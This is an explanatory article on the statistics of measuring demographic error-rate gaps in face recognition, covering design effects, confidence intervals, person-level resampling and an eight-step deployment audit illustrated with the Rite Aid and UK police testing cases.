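Two datasets contain different people, so a matcher's error rates will differ between them even if the photographs, labels and pairs are otherwise equivalent. When two groups have similar true error rates, chance alone can reverse their ranking. Testers easily overlook this because a dataset with thousands of pairs seems too large for chance to matter.

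### Why thousands of pairs can be a small sample

Five photographs of one person form ten genuine pairs. If one photograph is badly blurred, all four pairs that include it may fail. A tester therefore learns less from ten pairs of one person's photographs than from ten pairs that each show a different person.

Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, describe this dependence with a correlation, ρ, between the results of one person's pairs. If the FNMR is 2% and ρ is 0.3, a person who fails on one pair has a 31% chance of failing on any other. For n people with m genuine pairs each:

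variance of the measured FNMR = FNMR × (1 − FNMR) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ (n × m)

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

Suppose a test has two groups of 200 people, with 10 genuine pairs per person and a ρ of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so each group's 2,000 pairs are worth about 540 independent ones. If the measured FNMRs are 2% and 3%, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of its chance error) is:

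√(0.02 × 0.98/540 + 0.03 × 0.97/540) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

The one-point gap is only about one standard error. Two groups with equal true rates would show a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Treating all 2,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.49 points, and the gap would then just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors.

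Adding photographs of the same people helps only up to a point, because the effective sample size cannot exceed n/ρ, which is 667 in this example. The tester would need about 1,400 people per group, with ten pairs each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between error rates of 2% and 3%.

A tester can estimate ρ from how often one person's pairs fail together. Schuckers and colleagues ran simulations with values from 0.05 to 0.45, which they chose to cover earlier estimates from biometric data. In the example, the effective sample would be about 1,380 if ρ were 0.05 and about 400 if it were 0.45.

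### Why impostor pairs need different treatment

The design effect does not carry over to impostor pairs, because each pair involves two people and overlaps with every other pair that includes either of them. If the matcher confuses one woman's face with many others, it can produce false matches between her and people throughout her group.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance for G people with equal numbers of images:

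variance of the measured FMR = [2V + 4(G − 2)C] ÷ [G(G − 1)]

Two pairs of people that have one person in common can have correlated false match rates. With 200 people, if the covariance between two such pairs is only 1/396 of the variance for a single pair, the variance of the average false match rate over all pairs is twice what it would be if the pairs were independent.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on IJB-C, whose official test has 15.6 million impostor comparisons. The study used one fixed ArcFace matcher and resampled the people 1,000 times.

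| FMR | False matches observed | Effective number of comparisons | Equivalent independent false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,563 | 1.2 million | 121 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 156 | 1.5 million | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 2.7 million | 2.7 |

A common rule in biometrics requires at least 30 errors for a usable estimate, and a looser one requires ten. IJB-C as a whole meets the stricter rule only at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and it meets neither at 1 in a million. A racial group with a quarter of the people would supply only about a sixteenth of all possible pairs, so its FMR would be much less certain.

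### Which confidence intervals work

95% confidence intervals should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The percentage that actually do is called the coverage of the method used to calculate them. Fogliato and colleagues checked the coverage of six methods on simulated data, mostly with 50 people and five images of each. Several of the methods are bootstraps, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data.

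| Method | How it works | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wilson | Formula that treats pairs as independent | Too low, except when errors are rare |
| Subsets bootstrap | Redraws people, with all their pairs | Too low for FMR at every rate tested |
| Two-level bootstrap | Redraws people, then their pairs | Too low for FMR at every rate tested |
| Vertex bootstrap | Redraws people and weights pairs by both | Near 95% when errors are common, unreliable when they are rare |
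| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 and multiplies the two weights in a pair | Near 95% when errors are common, unreliable when they are rare |
| Adjusted Wilson | Wilson formula with the effective sample | Generally near 95% |

They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval, with the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps as alternatives when errors are common. They advise strongly against the first three methods, which in one simulation could have led a tester to conclude that one of two equally accurate matchers was worse.

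The subsets bootstrap fails on impostor pairs because it weights each pair by the average of its two people's weights instead of multiplying them. If a resample includes one person twice and the other once, the pair counts 1.5 times instead of twice. Fogliato and colleagues' variance formulas imply that the method captures only about a quarter of the true variance in a large dataset where C dominates. Its intervals are then about half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true value only about 67% of the time.

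For a measured error rate p and an effective sample N, the adjusted Wilson interval is:

[Np + z²/2 ± z√(Np(1 − p) + z²/4)] ÷ (N + z²)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. In the example with 200 people per group, the interval is 1.1% to 3.6% for the group with an FNMR of 2%, and 1.9% to 4.8% for the group with 3%. The formula also works when a group has no errors. If 200 people produced no false non-matches, the Wilson interval, with N set to the number of people, would be 0% to 1.9%. The bootstrap interval would be 0% to 0%, because every resample would also have no false non-matches.

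The methods did less well on real photographs. On samples of 50 people from MORPH, every method that Fogliato and colleagues tried, including the adjusted Wilson interval, had coverage below the intended level at an FNMR of 1%. One possible reason is that mugshots taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so errors on different people are related too.

### Resampling by person

Resampling can also show how certain a ranking is. It should redraw people, because redrawing pairs would treat them as independent:

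1. For every pair in the test, record the people in it, their group and the similarity score.
2. From each group, draw as many people as it contains, at random and with replacement. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. To calculate FNMR, count each person's genuine pairs as many times as the draw includes that person.
4. To calculate FMR, multiply the two people's counts. A pair counts six times if the draw includes one person twice and the other three times. Never treat two copies of one person as an impostor pair.
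5. If the test data determined the threshold, set it again from the resampled pairs, as Dai and colleagues did. If the product has a fixed threshold, leave it alone.
6. Record each group's error rate, the gaps and which group ranks worst.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a few thousand times.

The share of rounds in which a group ranks worst estimates the probability that it is the worst. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps gives an interval for the gap. In the example with FNMRs of 2% and 3%, the second group would rank worse in about 85% of rounds. It therefore probably has the higher error rate, but there is a substantial chance that the true order is the opposite.

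These shares can mislead. Even when four groups have equal true error rates, the group whose sample happens to have the highest error rate will rank worst in well over a quarter of rounds. A group with no observed errors can never rank worst on its own, however few people it has, so its Wilson interval is a better guide to its true error rate.

### Comparing the gaps in two datasets

Suppose group B's FNMR is 3 percentage points higher than group A's in one dataset and 1.5 points higher in another, and each gap has a standard error of 1.2 points. The first gap is statistically significant and the second is not, yet the two results are compatible, because the gaps differ by 1.5 points and the standard error of that difference is √(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7 points.

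Two gaps can also differ significantly from each other when neither differs significantly from zero. If the gap is 2 points against B in one dataset and 2 points against A in the other, neither is significant, but they differ by 4 points, or 2.4 standard errors. This does not establish that the ranking reversed, because the true gap might be near zero in one of the datasets. A tester can claim a reversal only if both gaps are distinguishable from zero and run in opposite directions.

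In Öztürk and colleagues' results, FaceLLM-8B's EER was 0.9 points lower on African than on Caucasian faces in IJB-C, but 7.4 points higher in RFW. If the comparisons were independent, the standard errors of those gaps would be roughly 0.9 and 0.8 points. The change of 8.3 points is nearly seven times its standard error, and would still be clear if dependence between pairs doubled the standard errors. But the gap on IJB-C is only about one standard error from zero. The data therefore show that the gap changed, but not that the model was really better on African faces in IJB-C.

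To calculate the uncertainty by resampling, a tester should subtract one dataset's gap from the other's in every round and check whether the middle 95% of the results includes zero. If the datasets share people, as BFW and VMER may, each round should draw each shared person the same number of times in both.

### Comparing many groups

Four groups form six pairs, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false alarm. If all four groups have the same true error rate and equally large samples, the chance that at least one gap is significant at the usual 5% level is about 20%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold for each of the six from 1.96 to about 2.64 standard errors.

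Testers should also choose the groups to compare before they see the results. If they instead pick the groups with the highest and lowest observed error rates, the gap will almost always be above zero, even when the true rates are equal, so a confidence interval for that gap that excludes zero is not evidence of a racial gap.

Schuckers and colleagues (2022) propose a single margin of error for all groups. In each round of resampling, they record the largest chance deviation in any group's FNMR, then set the margin wide enough to cover nearly all these deviations. Any group whose FNMR differs from the overall rate by more than the margin counts as different. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) uses this kind of margin to judge products that check people's identities online.

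*Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to 13,160 people in MORPH-II, using a fixed matcher trained on VGGFace2. The overall FNMR was 2.96%, with a single margin of 0.94 points for all the race, gender and age categories. White people's FNMR of 5.30% fell outside that margin. Black people's FNMR of 2.41% fell inside it, but mainly because they made up 80% of the people tested and so largely determined the overall rate. A tester who wants to know whether two groups differ should compare them directly.

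Comparing error rates by their ratio takes more data than comparing them by their difference. Schuckers and colleagues (2023) simulated six categories of people, with an FNMR of 2.5% and ten attempts per person. With 1,200 people, chance alone could multiply or divide a category's rate by about 2.5. With 400 people, that factor averaged 290, because some resampled categories had almost no errors.

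### Small groups in published datasets

Hong and colleagues tested their retrained models on a BFW set with 20 people per group and 25 images of each person, which gives 6,000 genuine pairs per group. With a ρ of 0.3, these provide only as much information as about 66 independent pairs, so an FNMR of 3% would have a standard error of about 2 points. One person whose pairs all failed would add 5 points to the group's FNMR. Each group also has 118,750 impostor pairs of images, but these come from only 190 pairs of people.

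Hong and colleagues repeated their training runs five times and found consistent results. But every test used the same 20 people per group, so the repeats cannot show how much the results depend on the choice of test subjects.

LFWA+ has a different weakness, which is that it includes few images of darker-skinned people. Majumdar and colleagues count only 560, against 9,830 of lighter-skinned people, and any test split would have fewer. For a classifier that is 90% accurate on both groups, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points for the larger group and 1.3 for both the smaller group and the gap, even if every image were independent. Adding more lighter-skinned people would barely make the estimate of the gap more precise. A larger sample also wouldn't remove any bias from wrong race labels.

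### FairFace and UTKFace

A study of attribute classification, rather than face matching, shows why a tester should look at both the size of a change and its cause. In *Reassessing demographic bias in face attribute classification*, Nemavhola, Viriri and Chibaya (2026) tested three networks trained on general photographs, without retraining them. They gave each face the race and gender labels of the most similar other face in the same dataset, then measured how often those labels were right.

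The gap in race-label accuracy between the best and worst racial groups was 11 to 13 percentage points on FairFace and 47 to 49 on UTKFace. Nemavhola and colleagues resampled each dataset 200 times to get confidence intervals for the gaps but did not test whether the gaps differed between datasets. For race, the difference is too large for chance to plausibly explain. Even if each gap had a standard error of 5 points, the increase of about 36 points with ResNet50, one of the networks, would be five times the standard error of the increase.

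The gender results are less clear. ResNet50 was more accurate on men by 3.2 points on FairFace and 1.9 points on UTKFace, and both gaps were statistically significant. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 1.0 and 0.5 points. The difference between the gaps is about 1.1 standard errors, so these results do not show that the gender gap changed.

The larger race gap on UTKFace may come from its mix of images rather than from networks representing some races worse. FairFace was designed to balance the racial groups, but UTKFace is uneven. Majumdar and colleagues counted 10,076 images of lighter-skinned people and 4,525 of darker-skinned people among its roughly 23,700 images. A network that chose the "most similar" face at random would correctly label about 43% of the lighter-skinned group and 19% of the darker-skinned group, a gap of 24 points from the mix of images alone.

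## Auditing a system before deployment

An audit before deployment estimates how often a system will make mistakes on the people it will scan. Benchmarks can help an auditor discard bad matchers, but the group with the highest error rate can change from one dataset to the next, so the final decision should rest on a test at the site. The audit has eight steps.

### 1. State the use and the harm of each error

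According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged that staff acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them (including an 11-year-old girl), told them to leave or called the police. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". Rite Aid settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

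Rite Aid had considered the harm to itself but not to its customers. An auditor should list everyone an error could hurt, which depends on how the system is used. At a locked door, a false non-match shuts out a rightful user. With live cameras, a false match sends a guard or police officer to a passer-by. When police search a database for a face from a crime scene, a false match implicates someone in the database who may have been nowhere near the scene.

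### 2. Fix the version, camera, gallery and threshold

British police search the Police National Database with Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested that version without retraining it. Biometric Update reported that version 5.9 was already available, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. Any such improvements would not help a force still running 5.5, and a buyer of 5.9 cannot rely on the laboratory's results because they are for the older version.

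The laboratory searched photographs of 401 volunteers against about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from each of six groups defined by ethnicity and sex. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. "Asian" here covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian backgrounds, so it is closer to RFW's "Indian" category than to its "Asian" category.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which left almost no room for a racial gap. The table gives the false negative identification rates ("misses") and false positive identification rates at two thresholds.

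| | Misses at 0.9 | Misses at 0.8 | False positives at 0.9 | False positives at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 5.5% |
| White | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.04% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 17.0% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, Black people had the most misses and nobody had a false positive. At 0.8, White people had slightly more misses than the other two groups, while Black women had far more false positives than anyone else. Auditors therefore cannot identify the worst-off group without specifying a threshold.

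Operators also have reasons to change the settings later. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces complained that a more accurate version of the database search produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to use the more biased version.

The auditor must also set the size and racial mix of the gallery and, for police searches, the mix of people in the search images. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7. If the search images came equally from all six groups, 37% of these candidates would be Black women and 4% White men. If the search images followed arrest figures, 9% would be Black women and 29% White men. White men would then be the largest group of false candidates, even though the software has the lowest false positive rate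 for them. Black women would still be heavily overrepresented, because they make up only 1% of arrests, while White men make up 69%.

### 3. Describe the people who will be scanned

The auditor needs to know how many people from each group will pass the camera on an ordinary day. A survey at the site is the best source. National census figures are a poor substitute because operators rarely place cameras evenly across a country. The FTC alleged that about 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest.

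An audit should group people by race and sex together wherever there are enough people in each group. In the Police National Database test, the false positive rate for Black people at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.5% overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

### 4. Choose benchmarks that differ in labels and images

Auditing a system on two benchmarks gives a more useful warning if the benchmarks have different sources, such as official portraits of people who stated their own race and web photographs that annotators labelled. BFW and VMER both draw on VGGFace2, so a ranking that holds on both may reflect only their shared photographs.

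The auditor should run the same version of the matcher at the same score threshold on both benchmarks, and check how each benchmark forms its pairs. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* notes that BFW pairs different people at random by default, while RFW deliberately uses hard pairs. The paper also reports having to correct the RFW entries for a few people who were listed under more than one ethnicity.

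If the benchmarks disagree on the worst-off group, averaging the two rankings only hides the problem. The auditor should look for a cause, starting with the cheapest checks:

| Possible cause | What to check | Result that points to this cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or error measure | Rescore both benchmarks at the site's threshold, with FMR and FNMR separate | The rankings now agree | Use the rescored results |
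| Chance | Resample by person, and count the people behind the errors | The order often flips, or a few people cause most errors | Treat the order as unknown and add people, not photographs |
| Labels | Relabel the people involved in errors, and a sample of the rest, by one rule | The ranking changes with the labels | Use the site's own categories, split more finely if possible |
| Images or pairs | Match the benchmarks on brightness, sharpness, pose, time between photographs and choice of pairs | The rankings converge | Trust the images closest to the site's, and improve the camera or lighting |
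| Gallery (identification only) | Repeat the searches with the planned size and racial mix | Pair-by-pair rankings agree but search rankings do not | Use the results for the planned gallery |
| Still unknown | Confirm that no check above removes the disagreement | The disagreement exceeds chance | Treat every group that came last on either benchmark as possibly worst off, and make the site test large enough for each |

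Several causes can act together, so the auditor should run the remaining checks even after one narrows the disagreement. If the cause stays unknown and the system cannot be tested on site, the operator should not use it where a mistake could lead to a search, an arrest or the loss of a service.

### 5. Test on a sample from the site

In 2022, volunteers in London and Cardiff each walked past live police cameras about ten times, among the ordinary crowd. Staff recorded every walk by scanning a barcode on the volunteer's badge. The resulting dataset was used first in the National Physical Laboratory's test of NEC's NeoFace software (2023) and later in the Police National Database test. For the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers ran Corsight's software on the recorded video, again without retraining it.

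Reusing the recordings is cheaper than running a new test and lets a buyer compare systems on the same people. But all the filming took place in bright summer weather, so the results are little help in predicting how a system will perform on a wet evening in January. The volunteers were actors, extras and police cadets, who may differ from the people police usually scan.

Groups in an audit can easily end up being tested on different days, which can distort comparisons between them. Corsight's software missed 15.8% of the volunteers' walks on July 7 and 6.7% on July 28. More Black volunteers came on July 28 than on any other date, and the laboratory notes that this contributed to the differences between groups. An auditor should spread every group across the same days, hours and cameras.

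### 6. Report every group's errors with intervals

For verification, the report should give each group's false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR). For identification, it should give the false positive and miss rates per search. Both reports should also count the people whose faces the system failed to detect. The table shows the false positive rates for Corsight's software with a gallery of about 180,000 images.

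| | Threshold 40 | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.27% | 0.71% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Black | 6.98% | 3.52% | 1.71% | 0.54% |
| White | 0.30% | 0.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% |

At a threshold of 55, the miss rates were 9.3% for Asian, 9.2% for Black and 12.4% for White people, and the differences were not statistically significant. With Cognitec's software at a threshold of 0.9, Black people had the most misses, so the ranking changed between the two tests, which used different software and different images of the same volunteers. In both tests, White people had the lowest false positive rate and Black women the highest, wherever there were enough errors to compare. Rankings for false matches were also more stable than rankings for false non-matches in NIST's government datasets.

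The National Physical Laboratory called Corsight's software equitable at 55 because the gaps there were not statistically significant. That is weak evidence, since only three volunteers had any false alerts, and the group rates imply that one Black woman had five of the seven. If the 60 Black women count as 60 independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval for their rate runs from about 0.1% to 7.5%.

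Results at lower thresholds give more reason for confidence. The overall false positive rate halved with each rise of about 3.5 in the threshold. If the same holds for Black women, their 10.24% at 40 would fall to about 0.5% at 55, which is roughly one false alert per 1,900 walks with a gallery of 18,000. The system may therefore be acceptable at 55, but the lack of a significant gap does not show that it is, since a smaller test would have been even less likely to find one.

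The same caution applies to Idemia's replacement software for national police searches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes an independent test of the software, and Eastern Eye quotes the department as saying that the software has "no statistically significant bias". Readers need each group's error rates and the number of people tested to judge that statement.

### 7. Set the limits in advance

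The auditor should write down the maximum acceptable error rates before seeing any results, then compare them with the upper end of each group's confidence interval. An operator who sets the limits after seeing the results can always choose ones that the system meets.

The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for police in England and Wales, suggests that live face recognition should usually produce fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people (0.1%) who pass the camera and are not in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory accepted a statistically significant gap between groups if the group with the highest false alert rate still met that limit. At a threshold of 50, the estimated rate for Black women was 0.267% with a gallery of 18,000, which exceeded the limit, but fell to 0.027% with a gallery of 1,800.

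The safest plan sets limits on both each group's error rate and the ratio between groups' rates. A limit on each group's rate caps the harm to any one person but can permit a very large ratio, while a system that fails everyone equally would pass a limit on the ratio alone.

### 8. Repeat after any change

A software update, a new camera, a different threshold or a larger gallery can invalidate earlier test results. Operators often treat updates as routine maintenance and skip retesting. A police force that met the laboratory's criteria at a threshold of 50 with a gallery of 1,800 images would fail them if it enlarged the gallery to 18,000.

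Between tests, the operator should record whether each alert was correct. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Over a few weeks, one image enrolled in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Counting alerts for each enrolled image would have exposed the problem quickly.

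The evidence of a racial gap in Rite Aid's system is indirect because the company had no reliable count of false alerts. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts are more often wrong.

### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A railway operator wants cameras at a station to alert guards to 1,000 banned people, of whom 350 are White, 350 Black, 200 South Asian and 100 East Asian. A false alert means guards stop an innocent passenger. The operator allows at most 10 false alerts per 10,000 passengers for every group and a miss rate of at most 20%. For both rates, the upper end of the 95% interval must be within the limit. The operator's plan specifies one version of the matcher and two thresholds, standard and strict.

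The worst-off group differs between two public benchmarks. Benchmark P contains portraits of people who stated their own race, and benchmark Q contains web photographs that a classifier labelled by race. The auditors forecast the rate of false alerts for each group roughly, by multiplying its false match rate (FMR) by the number of its members in the gallery. For Black passengers, the FMR on benchmark P is 2 per million and the gallery contains 350 Black people, so the forecast is 7 false alerts per 10,000 passengers. The table gives results at the standard threshold.

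| | FMR per million, P | FMR per million, Q | Forecast alerts per 10,000 passengers, P | Forecast alerts per 10,000 passengers, Q | Site test, alerts per 10,000 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.2–5.6) |
| Black | 2 | 5 | 7 | 17.5 | 16 (9.9–25.7) |
| South Asian | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 (1.6–10.2) |
| East Asian | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 (1.0–8.7) |

An operator who had seen only the results on benchmark P would have expected the system to meet the limit for every group, with the worst results for East Asian passengers. The auditors rescore both benchmarks at the same threshold, resample by person, relabel the people involved in Q's false matches and a sample of the others, and match the images on brightness and pose. The results on P and Q still disagree, and the auditors do not know why.

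For the site test, the auditors recruit 300 volunteers from each group, and each volunteer walks past the cameras five times. A gallery of 1,000 faces would produce too few false alerts to count, so they search a test gallery of 20,000 other faces with the same racial mix and divide the resulting rates by 20. This is a good approximation while false alerts are rare. The auditors estimate a correlation of 0.5 between one person's walks, so each group's 1,500 walks give about as much information as 500 independent walks.

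The test produces 48 false alerts for Black volunteers, 12 for South Asian, 9 for East Asian and 3 for White. The Black rate is more than 2.64 standard errors above each of the others, which is the threshold after correcting for six comparisons. Black passengers therefore fare worst at this station, as on Q, and the system fails the limit for them. It also narrowly fails for South Asian passengers, because the interval for their rate extends to 10.2.

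At the strict threshold, the same walks produce 6 false alerts for Black volunteers, 3 for South Asian and none for the others. The operator's passenger survey turns these rates into expected false alerts per day:

| | Passengers per day | False alerts per day, standard threshold | False alerts per day, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25,000 | 2.5 (0.4–14) | 0 (0–9.5) |
| Black | 6,000 | 9.6 (5.9–15.4) | 1.2 (0.3–4.3) |
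| South Asian | 15,000 | 6.0 (2.3–15.3) | 1.5 (0.3–8.4) |
| East Asian | 4,000 | 1.2 (0.4–3.5) | 0 (0–1.5) |

At the standard threshold, Black passengers would make up 12% of the traffic but receive half of the false alerts. At the strict threshold, every group meets the limit on false alerts. In a second run, the auditors enrol the volunteers to measure misses. The miss rates at the strict threshold are 11% for White, 10% for Black, 12% for South Asian and 13% for East Asian volunteers, with intervals of about three percentage points either way. These rates are roughly double those at the standard threshold but still within the 20% limit.

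The operator can therefore deploy the system at the strict threshold, with this version and this gallery. If the gallery doubled to 2,000 people with the same mix, the upper end of the interval for Black passengers would rise from about 7 to about 14 per 10,000 and exceed the limit.

### What the international standard requires

Testers who want to conform to ISO/IEC 19795-10, which ISO (2024) published with its partner body the IEC, must write a plan before the test. The plan must state:

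- the groups and error measures of interest, and the size of gap that the test is meant to detect
- how the testers will establish each person's group
- the target sample size and the reasons for it, with the accepted risks of a false alarm and of missing a real gap
- which conditions the testers will vary, hold fixed or control

Testers must also report any differences between the test and real use. The standard advises them to record each person's demographic group when they collect the images, and not to infer race from the face image, since a distorted image could affect both the match and the label.

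The standard includes a measure based on the geometric mean as well as the Gini coefficient. Scores that combine several gaps into one appear only in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. The standard gives no method for finding a gap's cause. It also specifies no acceptable gap, so a vendor can truthfully say that its test conformed to the standard even if the gaps were large.

ISO (2024) already lists the standard as due for revision. *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives January 2025 as the start date for that work.

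### Legal duties to test

A standard is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. In the United States, the FTC brought the Rite Aid case under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and one of its main charges was that Rite Aid failed to test accuracy. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. It also requires Rite Aid to test any biometric security system before deployment and at least once every 12 months. The tests must use people who have consented, closely replicate real conditions (including the role of staff), and measure any statistically significant variation in errors by race, sex, age or disability, alone or in combination.

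These terms bind only Rite Aid and businesses it controls. Other companies can learn from them what the agency considered adequate in 2023, but the terms create no general duty to test.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had breached this duty in its use of live face recognition, because it had never checked, directly or through independent testing, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not prescribe a particular test or a maximum gap between groups.

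Police had long been using the Police National Database software when the laboratory's results appeared in December 2025. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, said police had deployed it "without adequate safeguards in place". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. An audit plan should therefore state which regulators will receive the results and when.

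### Objections to auditing

Site tests are expensive, and the hypothetical audit needs 1,200 volunteers, more than most shops can manage. Operators with similar cameras and customers could share a test, as British police have done by reusing one set of recordings for several products, and each could then run a smaller check of its own site. A large test gallery also makes rare false matches easier to count without more volunteers. How much an operator spends on testing should depend on how much harm the system's errors could do. A phone that sometimes asks its owner for a passcode does not need the same test as a system that sends guards after people, and an operator who cannot afford to test the second kind has a good reason not to install it.

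An operator who collects no race data cannot find out whether one group receives most of the false alerts. Collecting the data is intrusive, and some people will reasonably refuse to give it, but an audit needs it only from consenting volunteers, not from everyone who passes the camera. In the police tests, the Metropolitan Police's data office kept the list that connects volunteers' names to their test numbers. Using software to guess race from faces would still be intrusive, because it would classify people without asking them.

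The most serious objection is that equal error rates do not make a use acceptable. Even if Rite Aid's software had been equally accurate for everyone, the company's choice of stores would still have exposed non-White areas to more surveillance and more false alerts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, that involved a face recognition error in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face and arrested him without corroborating evidence.

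Human review is not a sufficient safeguard either. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult faces, so a reviewer may be unable to catch its mistakes. An audit cannot settle whether police or shops should scan people at all. That decision belongs in the first step, and if the use is unacceptable even with a perfect matcher, the operator should stop there without carrying out the other seven steps.
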